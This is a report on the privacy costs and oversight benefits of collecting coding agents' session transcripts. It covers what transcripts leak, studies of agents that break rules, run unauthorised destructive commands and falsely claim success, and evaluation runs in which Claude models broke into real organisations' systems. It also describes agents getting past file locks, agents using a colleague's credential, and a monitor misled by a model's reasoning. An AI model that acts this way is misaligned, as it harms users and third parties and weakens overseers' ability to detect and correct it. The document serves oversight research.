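# Privacy tradeoffs in collecting coding agents' transcripts for oversight and debugging

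## What a coding agent records and where the record goes

A coding agent is an AI program that does programming work by reading files, editing code and running commands. A local coding agent does this on the developer's machine, although its language model usually runs on the vendor's servers. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. Both keep a transcript of every session, a full record of what the developer asked, what the model replied, which commands the agent ran and what they printed.

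Engineers want transcripts to see where a session went wrong. Safety researchers want them to find misbehaviour, meaning that an agent acted against its user's instructions, exceeded its authority, or misreported what it did. People cannot read transcripts in bulk, so a monitor does much of the reading. A monitor is an automated system, often a language model, that flags suspect transcripts. A transcript also contains whatever the agent came across while working, which may include a company's source code, a working password, or the names of people who don't know about the agent. Checking whether an agent opened a file it should have left alone requires some record of the opening, and in practice that record tends to include the file's contents.

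### How a session builds its transcript

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) of OpenAI describes the cycle that Codex runs. The program on the developer's machine assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, the name of the current directory and the developer's message, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a finished answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something on the machine, such as run a command. The program carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes essentially the same process for Claude Code.

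A coding agent's model receives information about the machine only through the conversation. It cannot repair a file without receiving the file's text, so file contents and command output have to enter the conversation, and the transcript, which records the conversation, contains them.

Codex also resends the whole conversation history with every call. OpenAI's interface has an option that would avoid some of this, but Codex doesn't use it. Bolin explains that this is mainly to keep each request self-contained, so that the server doesn't need to store anything between requests. Codex therefore sends a line from early in the conversation to the vendor again with each later call, until the history grows too long and Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

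*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much coding agents record in real use. It covers about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. A developer's request led on average to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. The median was only two tool calls, so a minority of requests with very many calls raises the average. A typical model call included about 119,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 875 tokens of new material.

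What a transcript contains also depends on which tools the agent uses. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from developers who publish their logs, and found that shell commands made up more than 45% of tool calls, ahead of file reads and edits. While a file read at least comes with a file name, a shell command can print nearly anything, and the developer may not know what until the output appears.

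Zhu and colleagues list what the two programs write to disk by default: session details such as the model and permission settings, the developer's messages, the model's visible replies, each tool call with its arguments, and each tool's output, all with timestamps. Almost all of it is raw text, except the model's reasoning, which appears in these logs only in encrypted form. Baumann and colleagues obtained reasoning traces from more than 6,600 sessions, so presumably some agents or versions leave the reasoning readable.

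### One session, step by step

The following session is an invented example that later sections also use. A developer at an online shop works in the directory `/home/mlind/northgate-shop`. One of the database tests has started failing, and she asks the agent to fix it. The agent makes six requests to the model.

| Request | What the model's reply calls for | What the tool output adds to the transcript |
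|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the failing test | An error: no database answers on port 5433 |
| 2 | Read `config/test.env` | The whole file, with the line `DB_PASSWORD=heron-5521-quay` |
| 3 | Print the last 40 lines of `logs/orders.log` | The port now in use, 5432, and lines such as `order 8812 failed: Ingrid Solheim, ingrid@example.com` |
| 4 | Change the port in `config/test.env` | Confirmation of the edit |
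| 5 | Run the test again | A pass |
| 6 | No tool: a closing message reports the fix | Nothing |

The developer typed one sentence, which contained nothing sensitive. The password was in the output of the second tool call, so the agent sent it to the model in requests 3, 4, 5 and 6. The agent sent Ingrid Solheim's name and address three times. If the developer asks a follow-up question in the same session, it will send the password, name and address again. The repair needed only a port number from each file. A narrower search might have found the port numbers, but opening the whole file is the usual way to look.

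The password is a secret, meaning a credential that gives access to something, like an API key or a private key. The customer's name and the directory path don't give access to anything, but the path has been in the conversation since the first request and identifies both the developer and the business. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) treats secrets and identifying details as separate problems, because tools that catch one can miss the other. The distinction matters for redaction, the removal or masking of secrets and personal data in a transcript, because a scanner that looks for strings shaped like keys will miss the name Ingrid Solheim.

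Xia and Park report a leak that began when a debugging command listed the processes running on a machine. The list included the full command line of an experiment, into which someone had written an Azure OpenAI key as a fallback value. The key leaked even though no one had opened a password file or pasted a key into a prompt. Data Leverage's *The Coding Agent Data Deal* gives an example from personal use, in which someone starts an agent in a documents folder to build a note-taking app, forgetting that one of the notes there contains a medical record.

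Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched 45 real coding-agent sessions and found strings resembling credentials in 16 of them, spread over 1,326 records. Many of those may be false alarms. Only 208 matches were high-confidence, and they contained only five distinct credentials. Each appeared about forty times on average, which is consistent with one careless line being repeated throughout a long session. The corpus is small and comes from a workplace, so the rate of roughly one session in three could be quite different elsewhere, but it is unlikely to be near zero anywhere that developers keep live credentials in project files.

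Listing such files as off limits has not always worked. The Register tested this for a 2026 article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. It put sample secrets in a `.env` file (a common place for passwords and keys), named the file in a `.claudeignore` list and asked Claude Code to read it. Claude Code read the file, although the model had described that list as a way to prevent this. Once the agent has read the file, its contents go to Anthropic's servers, as eve.gd's *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) points out.

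### Who has a stake in the record

The developer starts the session and is the only person who sees it happen. Her employer owns the code, usually pays for the account and accepts its terms, and may want the transcripts for its own audits. If she works for an agency, the code may belong to a client instead. The vendor supplies the agent and usually runs the model.

A company can buy access to Claude through a cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, and the choice of host affects who receives which data. On Foundry, for example, requests still go to Anthropic's infrastructure, according to *Data usage*, Anthropic's page on Claude Code's data flows.

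A failing test sent Ingrid Solheim's email address to an AI company, and nobody has told her. She has no account with the vendor and no settings page, so unlike everyone else involved, she cannot agree to the collection or opt out of it.

### The routes out of the machine, and the copy that stays

| Route | Does it normally carry prompts and file contents? | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Inference traffic | Yes, with every model call | Any use of the agent |
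| Telemetry | No: timings, reliability, use of features | Automatic |
| Error reports | Not by design | Automatic, when something fails |
| Feedback bundle | Yes, usually the whole conversation | The user chooses to send it |
| Data shared for training | Yes | An account setting or an agreement |
| Local copy | Yes | Automatic, but it stays on the disk |

Inference traffic is the prompts, file contents and replies that must pass between the user's machine and the model for the agent to work. It is easy to overlook because the tool doesn't show a dialog box for it. A feedback bundle is a transcript, with logs and perhaps a comment, that the user chooses to send to report a problem, and the tool asks the user before sending it.

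Suppose that after the test passes, Claude Code asks the developer whether Anthropic may look at her session transcript. She selects "No", and the tool uploads nothing. But the vendor's servers have already received the database password four times. **Declining to send a feedback bundle withholds an extra copy that the vendor would have kept for debugging, but inference traffic still reaches the vendor.** To keep the password out of that traffic, she would have had to keep the file away from the agent, redact its contents before the agent sent them, or use a model running on hardware that she or her employer controls.

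If she had selected "Yes", the tool would have uploaded the conversation, the transcripts of any subagents (helper agents that the main one starts) and the raw log from her disk. Anthropic states that it first redacts known key and token patterns but leaves source code and file contents as they are. `heron-5521-quay` follows no vendor's key format, so it might well have been uploaded unredacted, and the customer's name almost certainly would have been.

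The account's terms determine what the vendor keeps after the model replies. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts and replies. Some business customers can get zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines this as not retaining prompts or model responses after the company has processed a request. There are exceptions, including images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Not every customer can get ZDR with every model. Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition for businesses that want Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). ZDR limits only storage, so even under the strictest version, a password in a prompt still crosses the network and the vendor's computers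 still process it.

Telemetry is data that a tool automatically sends about its own operation. Anthropic states that Claude Code's operational metrics contain no code or file paths. It gives no such assurance for error reports, which go to Sentry, an outside company that logs software faults. An error message can include whatever the program was handling when it failed, so without inspecting the traffic, one can say little more than that error reports are not designed to collect code or file paths.

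In OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, telemetry has a second meaning, a stream of events that an employer can turn on and send to its own server. The stream omits the text of prompts by default, but it includes a snippet of each tool's output. If the agent reads `config/test.env`, that snippet could include the line with the password. OpenAI therefore advises customers to treat tool arguments and outputs as sensitive. The developer's employer can receive this data whether or not the vendor retains anything.

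Allowing training mostly lets the provider use content it has already received to run the model, so switching the setting off does not reduce what leaves the machine. If a user allows it, Anthropic may use the entire related conversation, and it may also use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train models for its safeguards team. Consumer accounts (individual subscriptions) generally let the user choose whether to allow training, while commercial accounts (business plans and the API) exclude it unless the customer opts in.

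An agent can also send data to outside services through MCP servers, add-ons that give it access to things like databases or ticket systems. Each service's own retention rules apply to the data it receives.

The local copy is easy to forget because it never leaves the machine by itself. Anthropic warns that Claude Code stores transcripts unencrypted, protected only by the operating system's file permissions, and that any credential a command prints ends up in them. So `heron-5521-quay` is now in two places on the developer's disk, the configuration file and a log she has probably never opened. These logs grow quickly. Willison (2025), who writes about his own use of such tools, had 379 MB of them. He called Claude Code's deletion of logs after 30 days "nasty" and published a setting that delays it for 274 years, which suggests that developers find their own transcripts useful.

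Some developers put their transcripts on the internet. Baumann and colleagues studied sessions from developers who had installed Entire, a tool that saves transcripts to a branch of the project's code repository, and had pushed that branch to a public site. The researchers removed personal data and credentials before releasing their dataset, but the developers' original logs were already public.

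## What transcripts have revealed about agents' misbehaviour

Public transcripts let outsiders see how coding agents behave in ordinary work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, gathered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories and looked for cases where the agent departed from what the developer wanted. AI companies have searched much larger private collections, and one search found break-ins at real organisations. Researchers also use old transcripts to build tests for new models. These findings are the benefit to weigh against the loss of privacy, and some of them required much less data than others.

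### What developers objected to

Tang and colleagues took 14,789 of the sessions from text files saved by SpecStory, a tool that records an agent's chat history. Developers had put these files in public repositories between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 sessions come from SWE-chat, the dataset of Entire users' logs, and date from January to April 2026. In about three-fifths of all the sessions, the agent worked inside a code editor such as Cursor. The rest took place at the command line, mostly in Claude Code.

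Tang and colleagues count an episode as misalignment if the agent failed to do what the developer asked or meant, and the developer then objected or corrected it in the chat. Buggy code therefore counts if the developer complains about it, although a bug isn't misbehaviour. The study leaves out any rule violation that the developer didn't notice or didn't mention.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. It read each session whole and listed possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each episode and rejected almost half, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. More than a third of the rejected records were about something the agent had supposedly failed to do but might have done outside the visible log. Partial transcripts can apparently lead to false accusations as well as hide real faults.

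Two experts checked 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. GPT-5.4 also labelled every episode by form, cause, damage and resolution, and its labels matched the experts' 82% of the time on average. It did worst on the severity of damage, at 64%. But the experts agreed with each other on severity only 71% of the time, so severity is probably hard to judge from a transcript.

| What went wrong | All episodes | In a code editor | At the command line |
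|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule or instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer meant | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the task | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

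The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. The rows for broken rules, misreporting and going beyond the task describe misbehaviour, and the other rows are mostly mistakes. Many of the rule violations were minor, such as continuing to ask for confirmation after the developer had told the agent to stop. Others were serious, including destructive commands that nobody had authorised. Misreporting usually meant announcing success too early. One developer asked an agent to verify that a task was completely finished, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer's next message reported a database error in the new feature.

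In 90.5% of episodes, the developers lost time and trust in the agent, but nothing was damaged. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority. In one case, the developer reported that the agent's changes to a cloud configuration had destroyed user data, and that its next change would have done so again. Among damaging episodes, 7.8% of those at the command line affected external systems, compared with 1.6% of those in editors.

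The study's figure for how often users had to step in covers only the 1,504 episodes, about 9% of the total, for which the log showed a resolution. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. In 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. The log doesn't show how the other 14,614 episodes ended. The study's definition also inflates the 91.5%, because it excludes cases where the agent corrects itself before the developer complains.

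Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of misalignment per developer message fell. Faulty code and wrong diagnoses became a smaller share of the episodes, while broken rules and misreporting became a larger one. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code more readily than obedience or honest reporting because correct code is easier to measure. If the trend has continued, it strengthens the case for collecting transcripts, because a test suite can catch faulty code but can't show whether the developer had forbidden the change.

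Even a full conversation often doesn't explain a failure. GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause of 27% of episodes overall, and of close to half for both misreporting and faulty code. Tang and colleagues propose recording more, such as snapshots of the project's state. That would probably help with debugging but would also copy more of the developer's code into the record.

The sample consists of people who chose to log and publish their sessions, so it leaves out private projects and most company work. It also leaves out developers who quietly undo a bad change in their editor. This probably inflates the share of broken rules relative to small bugs, because people tend to complain about broken rules but just fix small bugs. The sessions stop in April 2026, so models released since then aren't covered. For oversight, the biggest gap is misbehaviour that the developer never noticed, which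 this method can't find.

### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so the six made up three incidents.

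These runs were cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack, not customers' sessions. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it adds for customers. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional target. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other about how the environment was set up.

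In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it released harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on July 27 and reached two of them. Neither had noticed anything, and nor had Anthropic or Irregular, although the earliest of these runs dated from April.

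The evidence had therefore been in storage for up to three months. Anthropic found all three incidents within about a day once it started looking. It acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The offending runs were about one in 23,500, so a small sample could easily have missed all of them. Anthropic has since widened its monitoring. Until July, collecting transcripts had created whatever risks come with storing them but had not protected against these break-ins.

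The July review was also incomplete, because its search missed a batch of transcripts that Anthropic later found while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In September Anthropic disclosed that this batch contained a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. The incident dated from January 2026 and came to light in August, so a company that deleted such records after 30 days would have missed it.

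Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Claude was checking the records of other Claude models, so the result depends partly on how well Claude recognises this kind of behaviour. METR's investigation is meant to provide an outside check, and METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts and staff.

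### What the recorded reasoning added

Anthropic says closer review of network logs is one of the things that might have caught the break-ins. Those logs show which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data they exchanged, but not whether the model had recognised that the target was real, or why it carried on or stopped.

The transcripts included the models' written reasoning, which differed considerably across the three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the system as real in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then argued that the internet it had reached was simulated. An internal research model also treated its target as simulated for most of its run, but later concluded that the target was real and stopped. In a network log, that decision to stop would look much the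 same as a crash or a timeout.

These differences affect which fix would work. If a model attacks a real company because it has wrongly concluded that the company is fictional, a clearer prompt might prevent the attack, but it won't help if the model carries on after recognising that the company is real. In July, Anthropic leaned towards the first explanation and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

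By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had shown each tool output from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the session. The copies classed 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so in its reasoning for only three outputs, about 1%. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise signs that a system was real in isolation, but during the task it explained them away or ignored them in its reasoning.

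The researchers also edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, they added evidence that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model stated that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route. So a false belief that the target wasn't real can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour.

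Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often Opus 4.7 acted against the target. A notice that access was not permitted cut that rate from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. This suggests that the problem for Opus 4.7 was an unexamined assumption that it had permission.

Anthropic had presented the research model's decision to stop as encouraging in July, but it also looked less so after the reruns. When restarted from the same point, the model continued the attack more often than not. A single transcript is weak evidence of how often a model would repeat what it did.

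Researchers could not have run these experiments with only a summary or a list of commands, because rerunning a model from the middle of a session requires the text it had received up to that point. The models' written reasoning is less dependable evidence than it first appeared. Anthropic still trusts it, along with the models' answers to follow-up questions, more than its newer methods, largely because researchers have more experience interpreting it.

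### Old transcripts as tests for new models

Companies can also use their own staff's sessions to compare models before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

Outside researchers don't have this traffic. They can write artificial scenarios, but capable models often recognise these as tests and may behave differently. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, a research group in Singapore uses public transcripts to get round this problem (Lim and Neo, 2026). The paper studies overeagerness, meaning that an agent goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect while still pursuing the user's goal.

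A continuation audit cuts off a real session after one of the agent's turns. The model under test receives the session up to the cut and continues it for at most three exchanges. A second model, the auditor, plays the user and writes the output of any tools, so no commands run during the continuation. A judge model reads the whole transcript but scores only what happened after the cut.

Lim and Neo took 100 Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat, excluding those in which Tang and colleagues had found misalignment. They continued each session with three models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in three scenarios, for a total of 900 audits. In one scenario, the user asks questions but never requests a change. In another, the agent's own credential fails while a colleague's working credential is in a nearby file. In the third, the file the agent has to edit is locked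 against changes.

A judge compared audits with 30 other real sessions and picked the more realistic transcript of each pair. It picked the audits 42% of the time and the original sessions, before anyone had altered them, 43% of the time, so the continuation barely reduced realism. It picked audits that the auditor had invented from scratch only 29% of the time. In the full set of 900, no model stated outright that it was in a test, though five expressed some suspicion. One of the 100 unaltered sessions was also flagged.

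The realism comparison is fairly weak evidence because it uses continuations of only ten sessions. DeepSeek V4 Flash was both auditor and judge, so it may have judged its own writing leniently. The check for suspicion covers only what the models wrote. All the sessions began with Claude's work, so the other models may have reacted to a history that wasn't theirs.

The three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a ten-point scale of overeagerness, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score. The scenario made much more difference than the model. Agents used the colleague's credential in 1% to 6% of audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro most often. In some of the other audits the agent never came across the credential, so agents that do see it may use it more often than these rates suggest. When the user only asked questions, Kimi K3 edited files in 31% of audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15% and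 GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%. Some of these edits changed only comments or notes, which a user might not mind.

In the locked-file scenario, each of the three models tried to get past the lock in 87% to 94% of audits. An agent could reasonably take the lock for a broken setting, so Lim and Neo repeated the scenario with a written rule in the project's instructions that forbade changes to locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13% of audits.

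### How much of the record each finding needed

The locked-file result shows that a list of actions isn't always enough to identify misbehaviour. An agent that unlocks a file runs much the same command whether or not the project forbids it, and only the instructions show whether it was misbehaviour. Reviewers can answer other questions with less of the record, though a few require more.

| Question | Smallest record likely to answer it |
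|---|---|
| Did a test that should have been offline reach the internet? | Network addresses and times |
| Did the agent unlock a protected file? | The commands it ran |
| Had anyone forbidden that? | The developer's messages and the project's instructions |
| Did the agent report its work truthfully? | Its closing message and the relevant tool output |
| Did the model register that its target was real? | Its written reasoning, with other evidence to check it |
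| Would a clearer warning have stopped it? | Everything the model received, so that researchers can rerun it |

In the online-shop session, a reviewer would need the closing message and the output of the second test run to confirm that the agent had fixed the test. The reviewer would need the file's name to see that the agent had opened a log of customers' orders. The reviewer wouldn't need the database password or Ingrid Solheim's email address for either check; those would matter only if the agent later misused them.

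Tang and colleagues also used shortened transcripts. They kept the developers' messages in full but cut long agent turns to between 500 and 5,000 characters by removing the middle. When they repeated the search on 30 uncut sessions, the two sets of episodes overlapped by 82%. Most of the information needed to find developers' objections therefore seems to be in the developers' own messages. This makes redaction easier, because most of the file contents and command output is elsewhere. It wouldn't help with the break-ins, where no developer was present to object.

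An agent's written reasoning can help or hinder automated monitoring. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, on the three incidents from July. With the full transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the messages, tool calls and tool results, it flagged about 50%.

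The monitor flagged the internal research model's break-in only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. The monitor flagged nothing in the messages, tool calls or tool results. Such evidence may become rarer, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. For now, an operator who wanted this monitor to catch both break-ins would have to keep the reasoning and run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without it.

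## Choosing between user reports, samples and full collection

Anyone who collects transcripts has to decide which sessions to collect from and how much of each to take. The table lists six options, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| What the vendor collects | Faults it can show | Misbehaviour it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and timings | Crashes, slow replies, unexpected costs, a badly chosen setting | Very little |
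| Tool names without contents | Tools that keep failing, repeated retries | Use of a tool that the employer has forbidden |
| Redacted transcripts | Most faults, unless redaction removed the cause | Broken rules, false claims of success |
| Feedback bundles | Faults that users notice and bother to report | Misbehaviour that users notice and bother to report |
| A random sample of full sessions | Common faults, and how common they are | Common misbehaviour, including what users miss |
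| Every session | Rare faults too | Rare misbehaviour too, if the reviewer recognises it |

The order of the middle options is debatable. A feedback bundle exposes more of a session than a redacted transcript does, but the user chose to send it. A vendor that takes redacted transcripts from everyone could easily end up with more personal data overall than one that takes only feedback bundles.

Employers who use Claude Code can choose between similar levels for the data they send to their own servers. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the default data includes timings, token counts and the length of each prompt, but not its text. Separate settings add prompt text, commands and other tool inputs, and tool output. Another setting exports every request and response in full, including the conversation history.

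A log of tool names alone would often not show what the agent did. Shell commands are the most common tool calls, so many entries would show only that the agent had used the shell, not whether it had run a test or deleted a directory.

Suppose the agent in the online-shop session had made the test pass by deleting the line that checks the database, then said it had fixed the fault. Counts and timings would show a short, successful session. Tool names would show an edit followed by a test run, just as they would for a real fix. A redacted transcript would show the deleted line, because it contains nothing a redaction tool would mask. The developer would send a feedback bundle only if she noticed the deletion. A random sample of 1% of sessions would very probably not include hers.

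### How OpenAI and Anthropic tracked down faults

In September 2025, a growing number of developers complained publicly that Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI saw no immediate evidence of this in its main product metrics or its own use of the tool. The Codex team still investigated, and improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run the model. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

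Users often complained that tasks took too long, even though OpenAI's measurements showed that latency had improved. The explanation was in a few of the sessions that users had sent in, where the model kept retrying tasks with longer and longer timeouts. Timings of individual replies wouldn't show this, because each reply could be fast while the whole task took a long time.

The team combined several kinds of evidence to investigate another fault. User feedback pointed to compaction, the step in which Codex replaces a long conversation with a summary. Usage data showed that a growing share of sessions involved compaction, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose.

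OpenAI could find the slower hardware without reading any conversations. The team modelled how the share of users who kept using Codex varied with things like software version, time of day and type of hardware, then ran evaluations on each type. Some older machines did slightly worse, so OpenAI removed them.

Feedback was more useful for a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions, too few to change an average much, but a user would easily notice half a sentence of Korean in an English reply. Evaluations also ruled out several possible causes, including web search and recent changes to the prompt. The team found no single large fault that explained the complaints.

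It did miss one fault that was serious for the people affected. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes how he traced it in January 2026. Since October 1, a security measure in Codex had been removing certain environment variables, which are settings a program inherits when it starts. Some programs need these to find fast mathematical libraries or use the graphics card, and when Codex ran them, they switched to slower methods without reporting an error. In its release notes, OpenAI put the slowdown at tenfold or more and thanked Fitch for the investigation.

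OpenAI had run evaluations on every version of the Codex command-line program since 0.40, and the faulty change arrived in 0.43. Presumably the test tasks didn't depend on the missing libraries. Collecting more transcripts might not have helped much either, because a transcript shows a command that finishes correctly after some time, but not how quickly it would have finished outside Codex. Fitch compared the two environments directly, which required access to an affected machine but not to other people's sessions.

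Anthropic had a similar wave of complaints in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes:

| Change | What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| March 4: lower default reasoning effort | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Users said they preferred the higher setting |
| March 26: clear old reasoning after an idle hour | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had done things | Users' reports, then more than a week of investigation |
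| April 16: an instruction to write less | Coding quality fell | A broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations and internal use didn't reproduce the problems. The bug in the second change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the problems.

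For the second fault, counts might have been enough. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing cached text, which made each request more expensive, and Anthropic thinks this is why some users were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Claude Code can export the number of tokens read from the cache. Comparing that number before and after an idle hour would probably have exposed the fault, but someone would have had to think of checking it.

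In a public exchange from this period, engineers used telemetry and transcripts together. On Hacker News, bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, responded to a user's complaint by asking them to send a report from within the tool and post its ID. Another user posted five IDs, and bcherny read all five transcripts. Telemetry showed that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the new default as the cause. The transcripts showed that the model had made up facts, such as the version of a payment service's interface, in exactly the turns where it had written no reasoning. He suspected the feature that lets the model decide how long to think, and suggested turning it off.

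One user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the five transcripts tried it and got similarly poor results. Anthropic didn't list the feature among the three causes in its later account. Five sessions from one dissatisfied person were enough to form a precise hypothesis but not to test it.

Neither company's account mentions randomly sampling customers' transcripts. Volunteered sessions, combined with telemetry and evaluations, seem to work reasonably well for faults that users notice, although Anthropic took more than a month from the first reports to fix everything.

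### What users don't report

A user report depends on someone noticing a problem and taking the trouble to report it. Suppose three problems each affect 1,000 sessions, and one in twenty users who notice a problem reports it. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| Problem | Users who notice | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes files that the user needs | 900 | 45 |
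| The agent claims to have run a test that it skipped | 100 | 5 |
| The agent reads a colleague's credentials for no good reason | 10 | 0.5 |

A vendor that ranked problems by the number of reports would consider the first one 90 times as common as the third, although they are equally common, and it might never hear of the third. Agents that misreport their work make this worse, because users are then less likely to notice a problem.

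File deletion is among the easiest kinds of misbehaviour for users to notice. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, according to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux quoted in Willison (2026). Those few reports were enough to identify the usual circumstances, in which the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox and the model tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

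Users are much less likely to catch a false statement in a closing message, especially when they're in a hurry. *Feedback by Design* (2026), an interview study of people who use conversational agents, found that participants under deadline pressure passed along a model's output with minimal checking. Developers who treat an agent's "all tests pass" the same way won't know to report it when it's false.

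Statistical corrections can reduce selection bias in user feedback, but they need information from outside the feedback. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulated users whose likelihood of responding depended on the topic and on how satisfied they were. Averaging the responses misestimated quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A correction that started with good information about who tends to respond reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, while versions with weak starting assumptions were off by 22 to 33. A vendor could learn who tends to respond from a modest random sample.

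Collecting everything wouldn't make user reports redundant. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that a model revised with and without seeing the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, yet language models acting as judges frequently preferred the worse version. The study isn't specifically about coding agents, but monitors probably have the same difficulty, because they have to guess from the transcript what the developer meant.

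### How many sessions a sample needs

A random sample avoids the bias in user reports because selection doesn't depend on what the user noticed, but it can miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of sessions, the chance that none of n randomly chosen sessions contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in a fraction p of sessions, a random sample needs about 3/p sessions. Codex's language-switching bug would have required at least 1,200 sessions, and a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions requires about 30,000.

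The same arithmetic limits what a vendor can conclude from a sample with no bad sessions. If it reads 30,000 sessions and finds no bad ones, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 10,000. With ten million sessions a month, there could still be up to 1,000 bad ones each month.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad session. If a monitor catches only half of them, the sample has to be twice as large, because only recognisable bad sessions count towards the rate. The formula also assumes that sessions are independent. Tang and colleagues found that misalignment tends to persist across neighbouring sessions in the same repository, so 30,000 sessions from a hundred projects provide less information than 30,000 sessions that each come from a different project.

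Anthropic's break-ins are a useful test case for sampling, because their number is known and Anthropic had generally been reviewing a sample. The six bad runs it found in July 2026 came from three incidents, one with four runs and two with one run each. If Anthropic had randomly picked 10% of the runs and its reviewers had recognised every bad run among them, it would have had a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing all six and a 47% chance of catching at least one.

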